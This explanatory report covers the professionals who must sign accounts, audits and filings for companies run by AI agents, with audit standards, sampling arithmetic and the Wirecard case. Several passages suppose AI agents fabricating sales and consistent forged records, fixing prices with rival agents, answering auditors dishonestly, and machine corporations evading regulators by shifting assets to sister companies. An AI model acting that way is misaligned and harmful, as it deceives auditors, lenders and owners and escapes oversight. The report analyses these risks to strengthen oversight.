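# Accountants, Auditors and Lawyers Who Sign for Companies Run by AI Agents

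## AI-run companies and the signatures they still need

An AI-run company is a legal entity in which an AI agent makes the ordinary business decisions, whoever owns the company. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as ordering stock, paying suppliers and entering contracts, without a person approving each step. Few AI-run companies exist so far. One is Andon Market, a small San Francisco shop where an agent named Luna decides on stock, prices and daily operations, as Quinn reported in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026).

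Every company produces documents that somebody has to sign, such as accounts, tax returns, court filings and formation papers. Some of these need the signature of a licensed accountant or lawyer, and no American state gives such a licence to software. A company can therefore let an AI agent handle its purchasing and pricing and still sometimes need a human professional. That professional owes duties to people besides the client, can refuse to sign, and can lose the licence. This arrangement might give society a real check on AI-run companies, or it might produce signatures without the examination they imply. Legislators and professional bodies wrote nearly all the relevant rules with human managers in mind, so their effect on an AI-run company mostly has to be inferred from the wording and from how the same rules have worked on ordinary companies.

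### Four degrees of human involvement

"Run by AI" covers very different arrangements. In the mildest, AI only advises managers, who ask a model for a sales forecast or a draft contract and then decide for themselves. Nothing changes in law, and an accountant who wants to know why the company booked a sale in December can ask the person who booked it.

In many companies an agent may instead make the decisions while human officers approve them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user, from operator at the bottom to observer at the top. At the fourth level the user is an "approver", whom the agent contacts only when it fails at something, reaches a high-risk state or needs consent. The paper lists preventing "meaningless approvals" as an open problem. An officer who approves several hundred purchase orders a day without reading them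 has left the decisions to the agent, even though every record carries a human name.

A human owner can also provide the capital and leave all management to an agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a legal form for this, the "A-corp", whose human owners would be legally required to be identifiable. The owner would give a secure digital certificate to a high-level AI manager, which could pass narrower permissions to other agents. Only acts carrying the certificate would count as the company's, so an injured person could trace an act to the company and then to its owner. Delaware's draft bill for an "artificial intelligence company" divides the roles similarly, with an agent as manager and a single member responsible for the capital, according to two of its backers, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for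 agents*. Tracing an act to its owner shows whom to sue, but it does little to help an accountant find out why the agent paid a supplier twice, since the owner may not know.

Finally, a company may have no human in control at all. Erik Hoel (Bicameral Labs) and Anthony Aguirre (Future of Life Institute) call such companies "machine corporations", or M-corps. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports their central worry, which is that an M-corp that breaks the law faces at worst a fine or dissolution, because it has no person whom a court could imprison. It can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine, while a human-run competitor must also weigh the chance that somebody goes to prison. Hoel and Aguirre imagine thousands of M-corps registered in the Marshall Islands that trade in the United States or Europe and move assets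 to sister companies whenever a regulator goes after one of them. This scenario is hypothetical, and Hoel and Aguirre are arguing for restrictions, but the point about prison does not depend on it.

Scholars disagree about whether current law permits a company with no human in control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes law professor Shawn Bayern's argument that it does. An American limited liability company, or LLC, runs under an operating agreement, a contract about its internal affairs. Bayern argues that existing LLC statutes let this agreement give legal effect to the states of an algorithm, so software could direct the company without new legislation. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, argues that this kind of entity law would let algorithms operate beyond the effective reach of regulation. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) takes the opposite view from Bayern and holds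 that, under existing rules, an AI cannot establish a corporation without legal persons to oversee its management.

Part of this dispute may stem from the type of entity. Arbel and colleagues note that Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, which rules out an AI board there. Bayern's argument concerns LLCs, whose owners are much freer to write their own management rules. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez cite a more cautious version from a 2023 essay that Nay co-wrote, which says that nothing in the law of several states "clearly" prevents an agent from operating a company with no human in charge. The word "clearly" leaves courts plenty of room to disagree. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, Argentina's government has drafted a bill for "non-human corporations" that still requires a human legal representative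 and a human promoter with unlimited liability.

A company counts as AI-run when an agent manages it, whether or not it has a human owner. A company whose officers approve all of the agent's decisions without reading them is also AI-run in substance. For a professional asked to sign, the practical difference between these arrangements is who can answer questions about a decision: the manager who made it, an officer who approved it unread, an owner who was not there, or only the agent.

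### What a licence adds to a signature

One effect of licensing is to limit who may sign as an accountant or lawyer. American accountants must pass a national examination and meet their state's education and experience rules before they can practise as certified public accountants (CPAs). Prospective lawyers generally have to take a bar examination and undergo an inquiry into their character.

Licensed accountants must also follow an ethics code. The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) requires its members, which are professional associations, to adopt ethical standards at least as strict as the international code (IFAC, *Choosing the Right Service*, 2016). Under these standards, an accountant may not knowingly be associated with documents that contain a materially false or misleading statement. Accountants who ask few questions are less likely to know that a statement is misleading,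 and this rule alone does not make them ask more. The duty to check comes from the standards for each type of work, which differ widely.

A state board can enforce the professional code by suspending or revoking an accountant's licence, and courts can do the same to lawyers. Clients can also sue professionals personally over careless work, as can outsiders who relied on it, in some circumstances. Company officers also take legal risks when they sign, including prison in the worst cases. But an officer usually earns a living from one company, while a professional who loses a licence loses every client at once.

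This makes the professional's signature attractive to people who worry that companies can't be imprisoned. Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one human whom outsiders can identify, who really controls it and who answers for its acts. Markovic says they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to fill this role. Using licensed professionals would partly help, because a hired signer with a licence risks losing other income. How much it helps depends on the odds of getting caught and on how much the licence is worth to its holder. A body of legal theory several decades old covers this subject.

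### Why a third party might refuse, and why it might not

In law and economics, a gatekeeper is a third party who can stop misconduct by refusing the approval or service that it needs. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the standard treatment of the idea, the law professor Reinier Kraakman asks when the law should impose liability on people who neither commit the misconduct nor chiefly profit from it, but might be able to prevent it. He treats this liability as a supplement to punishing wrongdoers directly, with practical difficulties and costs of its own. Gatekeepers therefore matter more where direct punishment works badly, which would include AI-run companies if Hoel and Aguirre are right that fines alone deter less than fines plus prison.

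John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, supplied the best-known account of why a gatekeeper would bother to refuse. Coffee, in *Understanding Enron*, describes auditors, securities analysts and lawyers as "reputational intermediaries": they pledge their own good name to vouch for information that investors cannot easily verify. His reasoning fits into one inequality. A self-interested professional refuses when

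p × (R + L) > B

where B is the gain from going along with the client, p is the chance that the wrong comes to light and the blame reaches the signer, R is the business that the signer would then lose, and L is the bill for damages and penalties.

Suppose a client brings in half a percent of an accounting firm's revenue, and a scandal would cost the firm half its business. Leaving damages aside, the firm is better off refusing to sign once the chance of exposure exceeds one percent. If the client brings in 20 percent of revenue, that chance must exceed 40 percent. Coffee told Multinational Monitor (2002) that the old type of auditor had many clients, each paying at most about one percent of its revenue, and would have been irrational to risk its reputation for any one of them.

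The weak point is that the client picks the gatekeeper and pays the fee. In its last year with the energy company Enron, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $27 million from the audit and $28 million from advisory work, according to Coffee. It withdrew its certificate only about a month before Enron failed, when it decided the company had to restate three years of earnings.

Coffee attributes this to a rise in B and a fall in L. Consulting made each audit client worth more, and auditors had come to see the audit as a way to gain access to senior management. Meanwhile, the Supreme Court's *Central Bank of Denver* decision had ended liability for aiding and abetting in private securities suits. A federal statute then made suits against auditors harder to start. Unless the plaintiffs could prove that the auditor actually knew of the falsehood, the statute also generally limited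 the auditor's share of a judgment to its share of the fault, which Coffee estimates at 10 to 20 percent on average.

The evidence for this account is suggestive but not conclusive. In *What Caused Enron?*, Coffee (2004) himself calls Enron too idiosyncratic a case to prove a systematic failure. He relies instead on a count by Andersen, Enron's auditor, in which earnings restatements rose from 158 in 1998 to 233 in 2000. Restatements might also rise because regulators look harder, and the count cannot separate the two causes. Coffee's argument against the popular rival explanation, a decline in business morality, is stronger. He points out that people who infer this decline from a rise in scandals are assuming what they set out to prove. Evidence of incentives can at least be found in fee schedules and statutes.

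The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors of listed companies from selling them most kinds of consulting, and moves the choice of auditor from management to a committee of independent directors. Private companies don't have to set up such a committee, so an AI agent running one could choose the accountant who examines its own work.

Small AI-run companies pose little danger to an accountant with a mixed practice, who can afford to lose the little that each one pays. But if an accountant specialises in these companies and gets most of them through a single software platform or formation service, refusing to sign could offend the source of nearly all the work. Such specialists may also have little reputation to lose. Langenbucher's *AI Gatekeepers* finds this problem among firms that certify compliance with AI regulation. Established auditors and law firms enter that market with a reputation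 to protect, but newcomers have none, which gives them a rational incentive to issue overly positive certificates. Langenbucher also notes that concepts such as "fairness" lack settled definitions, unlike accounting principles. An accountant who audits an AI-run company's books therefore has clearer standards to apply than one who certifies its AI.

A poor examination can even suit the client. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024), a study of the outside experts companies hire to help them comply with the law, suggests that the gap between high expectations of these experts and their performance may be "a feature rather than a bug". Public enforcers treat wrongdoers more leniently when they have relied on outside experts, while the experts themselves often face little threat of liability. The study proposes that enforcers grant this leniency only where the expert is subject to a meaningful threat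 of liability, or at least to transparency. For lawyers, Gilson (1990) distinguished between whether they will want to be gatekeepers (the supply side) and whether clients will allow it (the demand side). Clients who can easily change lawyers can avoid those who would act as gatekeepers.

### Which papers need which signature

Outsiders easily confuse several of the services accountants offer. An attestation is a signed statement by an independent professional about whether someone else's claim meets a stated standard. Assurance is the degree of confidence the attestation gives. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets out the levels of assurance in *What is the difference between a compilation, review, and audit?* (2023).

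In an audit, the accountant studies the company's internal controls, assesses the risk of material misstatement, including fraud, and checks figures against evidence to obtain high but not absolute assurance. In a review, the accountant mostly questions management and runs analytical procedures, such as comparing this year's margins with last year's, and obtains limited assurance. An auditor gives a positive opinion that the accounts follow the accounting framework, while a reviewer reports only whether anything has come to light that suggests they do not. In a compilation, the accountant helps management put the figures into proper form and provides no assurance. The accountant need not be independent of the company if the report discloses the lack of independence. IFAC also describes agreed-upon procedures, in which the accountant checks specified items, such as a cash balance, and reports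 the findings to the parties who ordered the work, without drawing a conclusion.

A review depends heavily on management's answers. When an AI agent manages the company, the accountant relies largely on what the agent reports about its own conduct.

The table lists these services alongside the other documents a company may need. It gives the general position in the United States unless another country is named.

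| Paper | Who signs | Which companies must have it | What the signer asserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit report | An independent licensed accountant | Listed companies; others mainly when a lender, investor or regulator insists | The accounts follow the accounting framework in all material respects (high assurance) |
| Review report | An independent licensed accountant | Few by law; lenders and shareholders may ask for it | The accountant knows of no material change that the accounts need (limited assurance) |
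| Compilation report | A licensed accountant, independent or not | Few by law; small lenders may ask for it | The accountant helped to present management's figures (no assurance) |
| Tax return | A company officer, and also anyone paid to prepare it, who often needs no professional licence | Every corporation; a single-owner LLC usually reports on its owner's return | The return is true, correct and complete to the signer's knowledge, under penalty of perjury |
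| Court filing | A licensed lawyer | Any company that sues or defends itself in federal court; most state courts have a similar rule, often with exceptions for small claims | After reasonable inquiry, the legal arguments are tenable and the factual claims have, or probably will have, evidence behind them |
| Legal opinion | A lawyer or law firm | Companies that register securities for public sale; others when a lender or buyer asks | For example, that the company exists, has power to make the deal and is bound by it |
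| Formation papers | In Delaware, any person or even another company, without a licence; in Germany, a notary takes part | Every company | The document is the signer's own act and the facts in it are true |

For AI-run companies, the most important column is the one showing which companies must have each paper. Federal securities law requires listed companies to have an independent annual audit. Most private American companies have no such general duty, and the AICPA tells business owners that the client chooses between a compilation, a review and an audit. The AICPA standards for reviews and compilations are specifically for the unaudited accounts of nonpublic entities. Many other countries require audits of private companies but exempt the small ones.

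Those exemptions may fit AI-run companies unusually well. In the United Kingdom, a private company can generally skip the audit if it meets two of three limits: turnover of at most £15 million, total assets of at most £7.5 million, and at most 50 employees. A company whose agent does the work of an office staff will often meet the employee limit. It then needs to meet only one of the other two, so a trading business with few assets could have an annual turnover far above £15 million and still not need an audit.

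An owner might set up an online store as a Delaware LLC with an AI agent as manager. A formation service files the certificate. The agent chooses suppliers, sets prices, answers customers and pays bills, none of which requires a licensed professional's signature. Once a year the owner reports the profit on a personal tax return, perhaps with the help of a paid preparer. If the business never borrows from a bank that requires reviewed accounts, never sells shares to the public and never goes to court, it can trade for years without an accountant or a lawyer examining anything it does.

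The first question about any proposed check on an AI-run company is therefore whether a professional must sign at all. If so, the next question is what the signer can see. Markovic reports that evidence of an M-corp's intent would be in its reasoning logs, which might contain millions or even billions of documents. Markovic adds that people may struggle to follow the reasoning of some newer models, because of the formats their developers train them to use. An accountant with a fixed fee and a few weeks will at best read a sample of these logs.

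When an accountant refuses to sign, a listed company that cannot get an audit report risks being delisted, while a private company that loses its accountant over a voluntary review can hire another or drop the review.

If the signature is wrong, the professional, an insurer, the company (if it has any assets) or the person who relied on the signed document might have to pay. Markovic notes that in California, since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI cannot defend against a claim for harm by arguing that the AI caused it on its own. The rule applies to the people behind the agent, but it leaves open what accountants or lawyers owe if they signed relying on what the agent told them.

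## The annual audit when the manager is an AI agent

Suppose the AI-run online store grows and borrows from a bank, which asks for audited accounts. The owner hires an accounting firm, which follows the same steps as for any other client. Most of these steps rely on management. The auditor gets management to agree to certain duties at the start, questions it, tests its records, judges its plans and collects its signature at the end.

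The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which most countries use in some form. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies and inspects the firms that carry them out. For private companies like the store, the AICPA sets standards close to the ISAs. All of these standards assume that managers are people, so most of what the standards mean for the store has to be inferred from their wording.

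### Accepting the client

Under ISA 210, unless the law requires otherwise, an auditor may accept an audit only if management acknowledges that it is responsible for preparing the accounts, for the internal controls behind them, and for giving the auditor all relevant information and access to people in the company.

An AI agent could easily produce this acknowledgement, but nobody can sue it, fine it or bar it from running companies. A careful auditor would therefore want the owner to sign, and would have to check whether the owner can keep the promise. Access to people means little in a company with no staff, so the auditor needs to question the agent directly and see its instructions, logs and permissions. A software vendor may hold some of these, and an owner who cannot make the vendor hand them over cannot honestly promise full access.

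The AICPA issued a practice aid in October 2026 that covers this stage. According to Bacudo (2026), *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, the aid advises auditors to determine early how far a client's financial reporting relies on AI, either directly in the accounting or indirectly through other business functions. It also distinguishes AI from standard automation, because the difference may affect the risk assessment. A conventional sales tax program applies the same rule to every sale, while an agent may treat two similar sales differently.

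### Assessing the risk of fraud

Auditors look for three conditions that tend to accompany fraud: an incentive or pressure to commit it, an opportunity, and an attitude that lets people justify it to themselves. Both ISA 240 and the PCAOB's fraud standard, AS 2401, use these three conditions.

An agent has no bonus or mortgage, but its goal can put it under something like the pressure a human manager would feel. This happens, for example, when the owner has told it to keep annual sales above the level that the bank loan requires and it has a bad quarter. The auditor can read that instruction, which is better evidence of motive than auditors usually get. However, tendencies that the agent acquired in training do not appear in its instructions.

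The opportunity for fraud is easier to judge, and it is worrying because the store's agent does the ordering, paying and bookkeeping. Companies normally split these jobs so that a thief needs an accomplice. ISA 240 already treats management override of controls as a risk in every company, and the store may have no controls run by anyone other than the agent.

The third condition, rationalization, has no clear counterpart in an AI agent. People who steal often tell themselves that they are borrowing. An agent may need only an ambiguous instruction that it can interpret as permission.

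ISA 240 defines fraud as an intentional act by one or more individuals, involving deception. If the agent invents a customer without being asked to, arguably no individual has committed fraud, and the auditor might record the false sale as an error. The accounts need correcting either way, but a finding of fraud also makes the auditor reconsider everything else from the same source, while an auditor who finds only a software error could correct one entry and go on trusting the agent. It would be safer to treat any record an agent fabricates as suspected fraud.

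The revised ISA 240 applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2026, according to Ciferi, which tracks the dates of audit standards. The IAASB (2025) says in its fact sheet that an audit's inherent limits do not justify accepting less than persuasive evidence. So an auditor cannot excuse thin work on the store by saying that AI agents are hard to understand.

### Questioning the manager

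Auditors interview managers throughout the audit, but answers alone are never sufficient evidence. Interviews are useful partly because auditors can compare the answers. If the sales director and the warehouse supervisor describe the same December shipment differently, the auditor looks into it.

At the store, the auditor can question only the agent. It will answer hundreds of questions, and the auditor can ask it the same question in several separate sessions. Contradictory answers are a useful warning, but consistent answers are weaker evidence than agreement between two people, because every session draws on the same model and records. Researchers have begun to test how honestly agents answer such questions, and their results affect how much weight an auditor can give the answers.

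An AI-run company also has few potential whistleblowers. When PCAOB staff discussed fraud with the chairs of audit committees, the directors who oversee audits at listed companies, the conversation focused on whistleblower and hotline programmes as key ways to detect it, according to a summary on Mondaq. A hotline helps little if there are no employees to call it, though suppliers and customers may still complain.

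### Testing a sample of entries

Auditors usually check a sample of entries and draw conclusions about the rest. In monetary-unit sampling, the auditor treats every dollar of a balance as a separate item, selects some of those dollars, and examines the whole invoice each belongs to. A $50,000 invoice is therefore a hundred times as likely to be examined as a $500 invoice.

Suppose the store reports $20 million in sales. The auditor decides that up to $1 million of misstatement would be tolerable, wants 95 percent confidence that the true figure is not above that, and expects to find no errors. The sample size is

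n = 3.0 × 20 ÷ 1 = 60 invoices

The factor 3.0 comes from the chance that a sample contains no false invoices. If $1 million of the $20 million is false, each draw has a 5 percent chance of hitting a false dollar, and the chance that all 60 draws miss the false dollars is 0.95^60, or slightly under 5 percent. So if all 60 invoices are genuine, the auditor can be about 95 percent confident that less than $1 million is false. In practice, the auditor might pick a random starting point and take every 333,333rd dollar, so the sample always includes any invoice larger than $333,333.

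Now suppose that only 0.5 percent of the sales, or $100,000, is false. The chance of finding any of it is

1 − 0.995^60 ≈ 26 percent

In about three audits out of four, the auditor would miss the invented $100,000 in sales. The auditor would not have done anything wrong, since the sample was designed to detect an amount ten times as large. Raising the chance of detection to 95 percent would take a sample of about 600 invoices. But if the loan requires sales of $19.95 million and the store really sold $19.9 million, the invented $100,000 keeps the bank from calling in the loan.

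The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises a false invoice on seeing one. Let p be the false share of the value and d the chance that the auditor sees through a false document. The chance of detecting anything becomes

1 − (1 − p × d)^n

In the original case, with $1 million false and 60 invoices examined, suppose the forgeries fool the auditor four times out of five. Then d is 0.2, and the chance of detection falls from about 95 percent to about 45 percent. If d is zero, the auditor would find nothing even after examining every invoice.

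Sampling from recorded sales or debts also can't find a debt that the agent never recorded. Auditors look for missing debts in other ways, such as checking whether payments made after the end of the year were for debts the company already owed by then.

Sampling also doesn't find transactions that are unlawful or harmful but correctly recorded. If the store's agent had agreed on prices with a rival shop's agent, all 60 invoices would still pass, because each sale went to a real customer at the price on the invoice and on the date in the books. Under AS 2405, the PCAOB's standard on illegal acts by clients, auditors have a full duty to look for violations that directly and materially affect the accounts, such as violations of tax law. For other laws, including competition law, they mainly have to act when specific information about a possible violation comes to their attention. A store could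 therefore fix prices all year and receive a clean audit opinion, provided that nothing has come to light that would require it to record or disclose a likely fine.

The PCAOB is considering whether to modernise AS 2405. According to its agenda, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, the staff is still evaluating feedback and developing a project plan.

### Wirecard and the forged bank balances

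Wirecard is a German example of what happens when d is close to zero. According to RTÉ, the company was founded in 1999, processed payments for gambling and pornography websites, and later joined the DAX, Germany's index of leading shares. The accounting firm EY gave its accounts a clean opinion for 2016, 2017 and 2018.

Much of Wirecard's cash was supposedly in trust accounts in Asia. Auditors normally verify such balances with a bank confirmation, in which they ask the bank how much the client has and the bank replies to them directly. This is persuasive only if the client cannot interfere with the reply. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that EY had for years not obtained confirmation directly from a Singapore bank that supposedly held large sums for Wirecard, and had relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and Wirecard.

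In 2019 Wirecard hired another firm, KPMG, for a special forensic audit. KPMG could not confirm that the money existed (Fortune, 2020). On 18 June 2020, Wirecard postponed its annual results for the fourth time. It said that EY could not confirm €1.9 billion in trust accounts and there was evidence of "spurious balance confirmations" (Thomson, 2020, *High-flying German fintech Wirecard plunges as millions go missing*). Two Philippine banks told EY that the account statements it had seen were spurious. Within days Wirecard acknowledged that the money probably did not exist, and three days later it filed for insolvency, owing creditors almost $4 billion.

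Fortune reported that EY described an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world and argued that even very thorough auditing might miss such a scheme. An expert quoted by Fortune said that fraudsters either forge the bank's confirmation or bribe or coerce someone inside the bank to issue a false one on real letterhead. In the second case, asking the bank directly may not expose the fraud, so EY's argument has some merit. But the Philippine banks disowned the documents once EY asked them, which suggests that an earlier and more direct inquiry would have had a good chance of exposing the fraud.

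Germany's audit watchdog, APAS, found in 2023 that EY had breached its professional duties in all three audits. It fined the firm €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audit clients of "public interest", a category that includes listed companies. EY could still renew contracts with existing clients (Accounting Today, *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*). Five current and former EY auditors faced fines of €23,000 to €300,000 (Compliance Chief 360, *EY Germany Fined Over Wirecard Audits*). APAS did not formally decide whether EY had acted intentionally or negligently, a question that matters for the firm's liability (The Irish Times, *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work*, 2023).

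The fine was trivial for a firm of EY's size. The ban and the loss of several large clients probably cost it much more, which fits Coffee's view that lost business is a large part of what disciplines an auditor.

### Complete logs and consistent forgeries

An AI-run company could be easier to audit than Wirecard in one respect. Its agent can log every order, message and payment with the time and reason, whereas human managers make many decisions in conversations that leave no record. Software can then test every entry. Alkan reports in a magazine for accountants that EY's audit platform processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of journal entries a year, and quotes a KPMG executive who describes a move from sampling to analysing "entire data populations". If the store's agent has charged some customers twice by mistake, testing every entry will very probably reveal it, while a sample of 60 invoices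 might not.

People who fabricate sales also have to fabricate matching orders, delivery notes and emails, and they make mistakes because the work is long and tedious. An agent could write them all in minutes and check them against each other. In the November 2025 speech *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency*, a PCAOB board member warned that image generators had caused a surge in fake expense receipts, and quoted an executive at an expense-software company who tells customers not to trust their eyes. In another speech published by the PCAOB, a board member noted that AI can produce thousands or even millions of documents almost instantly and asked how auditors should approach the risks. By EY's account, the Wirecard fraud required accomplices in several countries. An agent would need fewer accomplices, at least for documents it supplies itself.

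Testing every entry solves the problem of sample size, but records that agree with each other are still weak evidence of honesty if a single agent wrote all of them.

Who keeps the record matters more. The store's customers pay by card, so the card processor has its own total of the store's sales. The bank has the balance, and the delivery company knows how many parcels it collected. The auditor can get these figures directly from those companies, as EY should have done with the banks. Logs kept by the AI model's vendor are partly independent of the agent. The agent may be unable to edit them, but they record what it wrote, which may have been false.

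A newer PCAOB rule covers outside information that reaches the auditor through the client, such as a bank statement that the agent downloaded and passed on. The PCAOB explains that the auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company received, kept and processed it, and must test either the information or the relevant controls. The rule applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Staff Issues Guidance on Evaluating the Reliability of External Information* (2025). The auditor decides what kind of testing to do and how much. If the agent runs the process that delivers the statement, it is safer to compare the statement with the bank's own record. The rule binds auditors of listed companies, so the store's auditor would have to take this precaution under more general duties.

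Even records from outsiders can mislead auditors. Two of the sister companies in Hoel and Aguirre's scenario could sell goods back and forth without either having any real customers. Real money would move through banks, and every confirmation would be accurate. This is why auditors have to look for undisclosed related parties, and an agent that can set up companies cheaply would give them many more to look for.

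### Judging whether the company will survive

The auditor must also consider whether the company can continue in business for at least about a year, which accountants call the going-concern question. Under ISA 570, management makes the first assessment and the auditor evaluates it. If the company is short of cash, the answer depends largely on management's plans to cut costs, borrow or sell assets.

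To judge whether managers intend to carry out a plan, auditors can look at whether they carried out earlier plans, why they chose this one and whether they are able to complete it. An agent's logs may help because the auditor can use them to compare every past plan with what the agent did. But this comparison is much less useful if the vendor has since replaced the underlying model, because the store then has a new manager and nobody yet knows whether it will keep to the old one's plans.

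ISA 570 lists the loss of key managers without replacement among the events that may cast doubt on a company's survival. A store that would stop trading if one vendor raised prices or closed the store's account faces a similar danger. The owner's intentions also matter, perhaps more than the agent's, since the owner can withdraw money or switch the agent off. An auditor who has doubts should get a written commitment from the owner and check that the owner has the money to honour it.

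### The letter that management has to sign

Before the auditor signs, management must sign a representation letter. The international standard for these letters is ISA 580, which IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 580* (2018) reproduces with some Irish additions. In the letter, management must confirm that it is responsible for the accounts, has prepared them as agreed, has given the auditor all relevant information and access, and has recorded every transaction. The standard's model letter adds statements about fraud, violations of the law and related parties, mostly limited to what management is aware of.

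Auditors must request the letter from managers with "appropriate responsibilities for the financial statements and knowledge of the matters concerned", usually the chief executive and the chief financial officer. In the store, these qualifications are split between the owner, who has the responsibility, and the agent, which has the knowledge.

ISA 580 does not expressly forbid software from signing the representation letter, although its guidance refers to "individuals". But a letter signed by the agent would add almost nothing to the audit, because the agent would only repeat what it had already told the auditor. Auditors ask for written confirmation partly to make managers think harder before they commit themselves, and this works best on people who have something to lose.

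The owner is a better candidate to sign. The standard allows managers to ask others before they sign, such as an actuary about pension costs or a company lawyer about pending claims, and by analogy the owner could ask the agent. The owner may also limit the statements to "the best of its knowledge and belief", but the auditor can accept this wording only if the signer has suitable responsibilities and knowledge. If the owner asks only the agent, he is signing his own name to the agent's account. He could also ask nobody and truthfully write that he is unaware of any fraud, even if fraud has occurred.

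The auditor can partly remedy this. Under the standard, auditors may ask management to confirm in writing that it made the inquiries it thought appropriate. The store's auditor could also ask what the owner actually did, such as whether he compared the agent's sales figures with the card processor's or had someone independent read a sample of the logs. The letter would then record some checking, not just the owner's lack of knowledge.

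Hiring someone to sign the letter does not solve the problem. Under ISA 580, the auditor must request a letter covering the whole period from managers who joined after the year under audit, even if they object that they weren't there. But the signer must have both legal responsibility and knowledge of the business, so an auditor should not accept a letter from someone they know has only the responsibility.

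If the required confirmations are missing, or if doubts about management's integrity make them unreliable, ISA 580 requires the auditor to disclaim an opinion, which means stating that he or she cannot give one. This applies even if the auditor has tested the accounts in detail, because an auditor can test only the records available. Finding that sixty invoices are genuine doesn't show that the agent has disclosed all its bank accounts. Only management can confirm that it has held nothing back. If it won't, whatever is missing could affect any figure in the accounts, so an exception for one item, such as "everything is reliable except inventory", would not be enough.

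The PCAOB's standard, AS 2805, is slightly less strict. If management refuses to provide the letter, the auditor cannot give a clean opinion and "ordinarily" has sufficient reason to disclaim an opinion or withdraw.

An honest exception has milder consequences. In an example from ISA 580, managers state that they have provided all relevant information except for records destroyed in a fire. The auditor may treat the letter as reliable and then consider how much the lost records matter. An owner could similarly write that the vendor deleted the agent's logs from before March.

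The letter is harder to assess when an honest owner relies on a dishonest agent. ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, explains that when a written statement conflicts with other evidence, the auditor must do further work and, if the conflict remains, reconsider how reliable management's statements are in general. Suppose the auditor catches the agent inventing a delivery note. The owner's integrity is not in question, but his letter depends on what the agent told him. On a sensible reading of ISA 580, the auditor should disclaim an opinion unless the owner can support the letter from some other source. But the standard refers to the integrity of "management", and an auditor who wants to keep the client could argue that this means only the owner.

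Once the auditor has the letter, a partner decides on the opinion and signs the audit report, which may not be dated earlier than the letter. A signed letter doesn't reduce the other evidence the auditor needs, so most of the assurance for the store has to come from the bank, the card processor and other outsiders.

### What regulators have said about AI at audit clients

Most official guidance on AI and auditing concerns the tools that auditors use. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), is written for the technical teams that develop these tools at audit firms. It covers risks such as a tool omitting important facts or an auditor trusting it too readily. It also has some bearing on AI-run clients, because it warns that misleading source data, which may include the client's own, can spoil a tool's output. If the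 auditor's AI reads what the store's agent has written, it may repeat the agent's falsehoods.

Alkan argues that the "readiness gap" lies in auditing the AI that clients deploy. He cites a 2026 survey of nearly 1,000 senior American business leaders by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, in which 78 percent lacked full confidence that their organisation could pass an independent audit of its AI governance within 90 days. Grant Thornton sells advice on this subject, and how it framed the question may have affected the figure. Germany's audit standards body has issued a standard specifically for auditing AI systems. Such an audit examines the software, so a company could pass it and still have false accounts.

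At a meeting of the PCAOB's advisory group on 5 November 2025, the acting chair and two board members spoke about AI (King & Spalding, *PCAOB SEIAG Meeting Highlights*, 2025). One speech described companies that were using AI to gather information for journal entries and planned to have it write the first draft of their accounts. By November 2026, the PCAOB's agenda included staff guidance on companies' use of "super intelligence" in financial reporting and separate guidance on auditors' use of it. The agenda does not define the term. The PCAOB is also considering changes to its standards on fraud and going concern, partly in response to new technology.

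On 3 December 2026, the chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, published a statement on the same subject, subtitled "The Guiding Principles Still Hold", according to Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The subtitle suggests that he sees no need for a new set of principles.

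The IAASB has taken a similar line. In August 2026 it proposed revisions to its standards on audit evidence, responses to risk and analytical procedures. *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (IAASB, 2026) would redefine audit evidence and tighten the requirements for evaluating whether information is reliable. It favours general principles over rules for particular technologies. Comments are due by 15 December 2026. In its work plan (2026), the IAASB aims for final standards in the last quarter of 2027, and for revised standards on specific types of evidence, including external confirmations, in early 2028.

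General principles do not go out of date with each new model. A duty to evaluate reliability already covers a delivery note written by an agent. But the principles do not establish who should sign the representation letter when nobody in the company has both the responsibility and the knowledge, and auditors competing for clients may each choose the answer that suits them.

The international ethics board for accountants, IESBA, added provisions on technology to its code that took effect in December 2024. They require accountants, including those employed by companies, to determine whether it is appropriate to use a technology's output for their intended purpose. The code binds an accountant who works for an AI-run company but not an AI agent that does the same job.

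### How often auditors fall short

All of this assumes that auditors do the work the standards require. The PCAOB checks this by inspecting a selection of audits. Its most serious findings, called Part I.A deficiencies, mean that the auditor signed without enough appropriate evidence. Ho and Flook report in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* that the latest results, published in August 2026, show a large improvement at the six biggest firms.

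| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The PCAOB chooses most of the audits it inspects because they look risky, which makes these figures higher than they would be for audits in general. The PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong.

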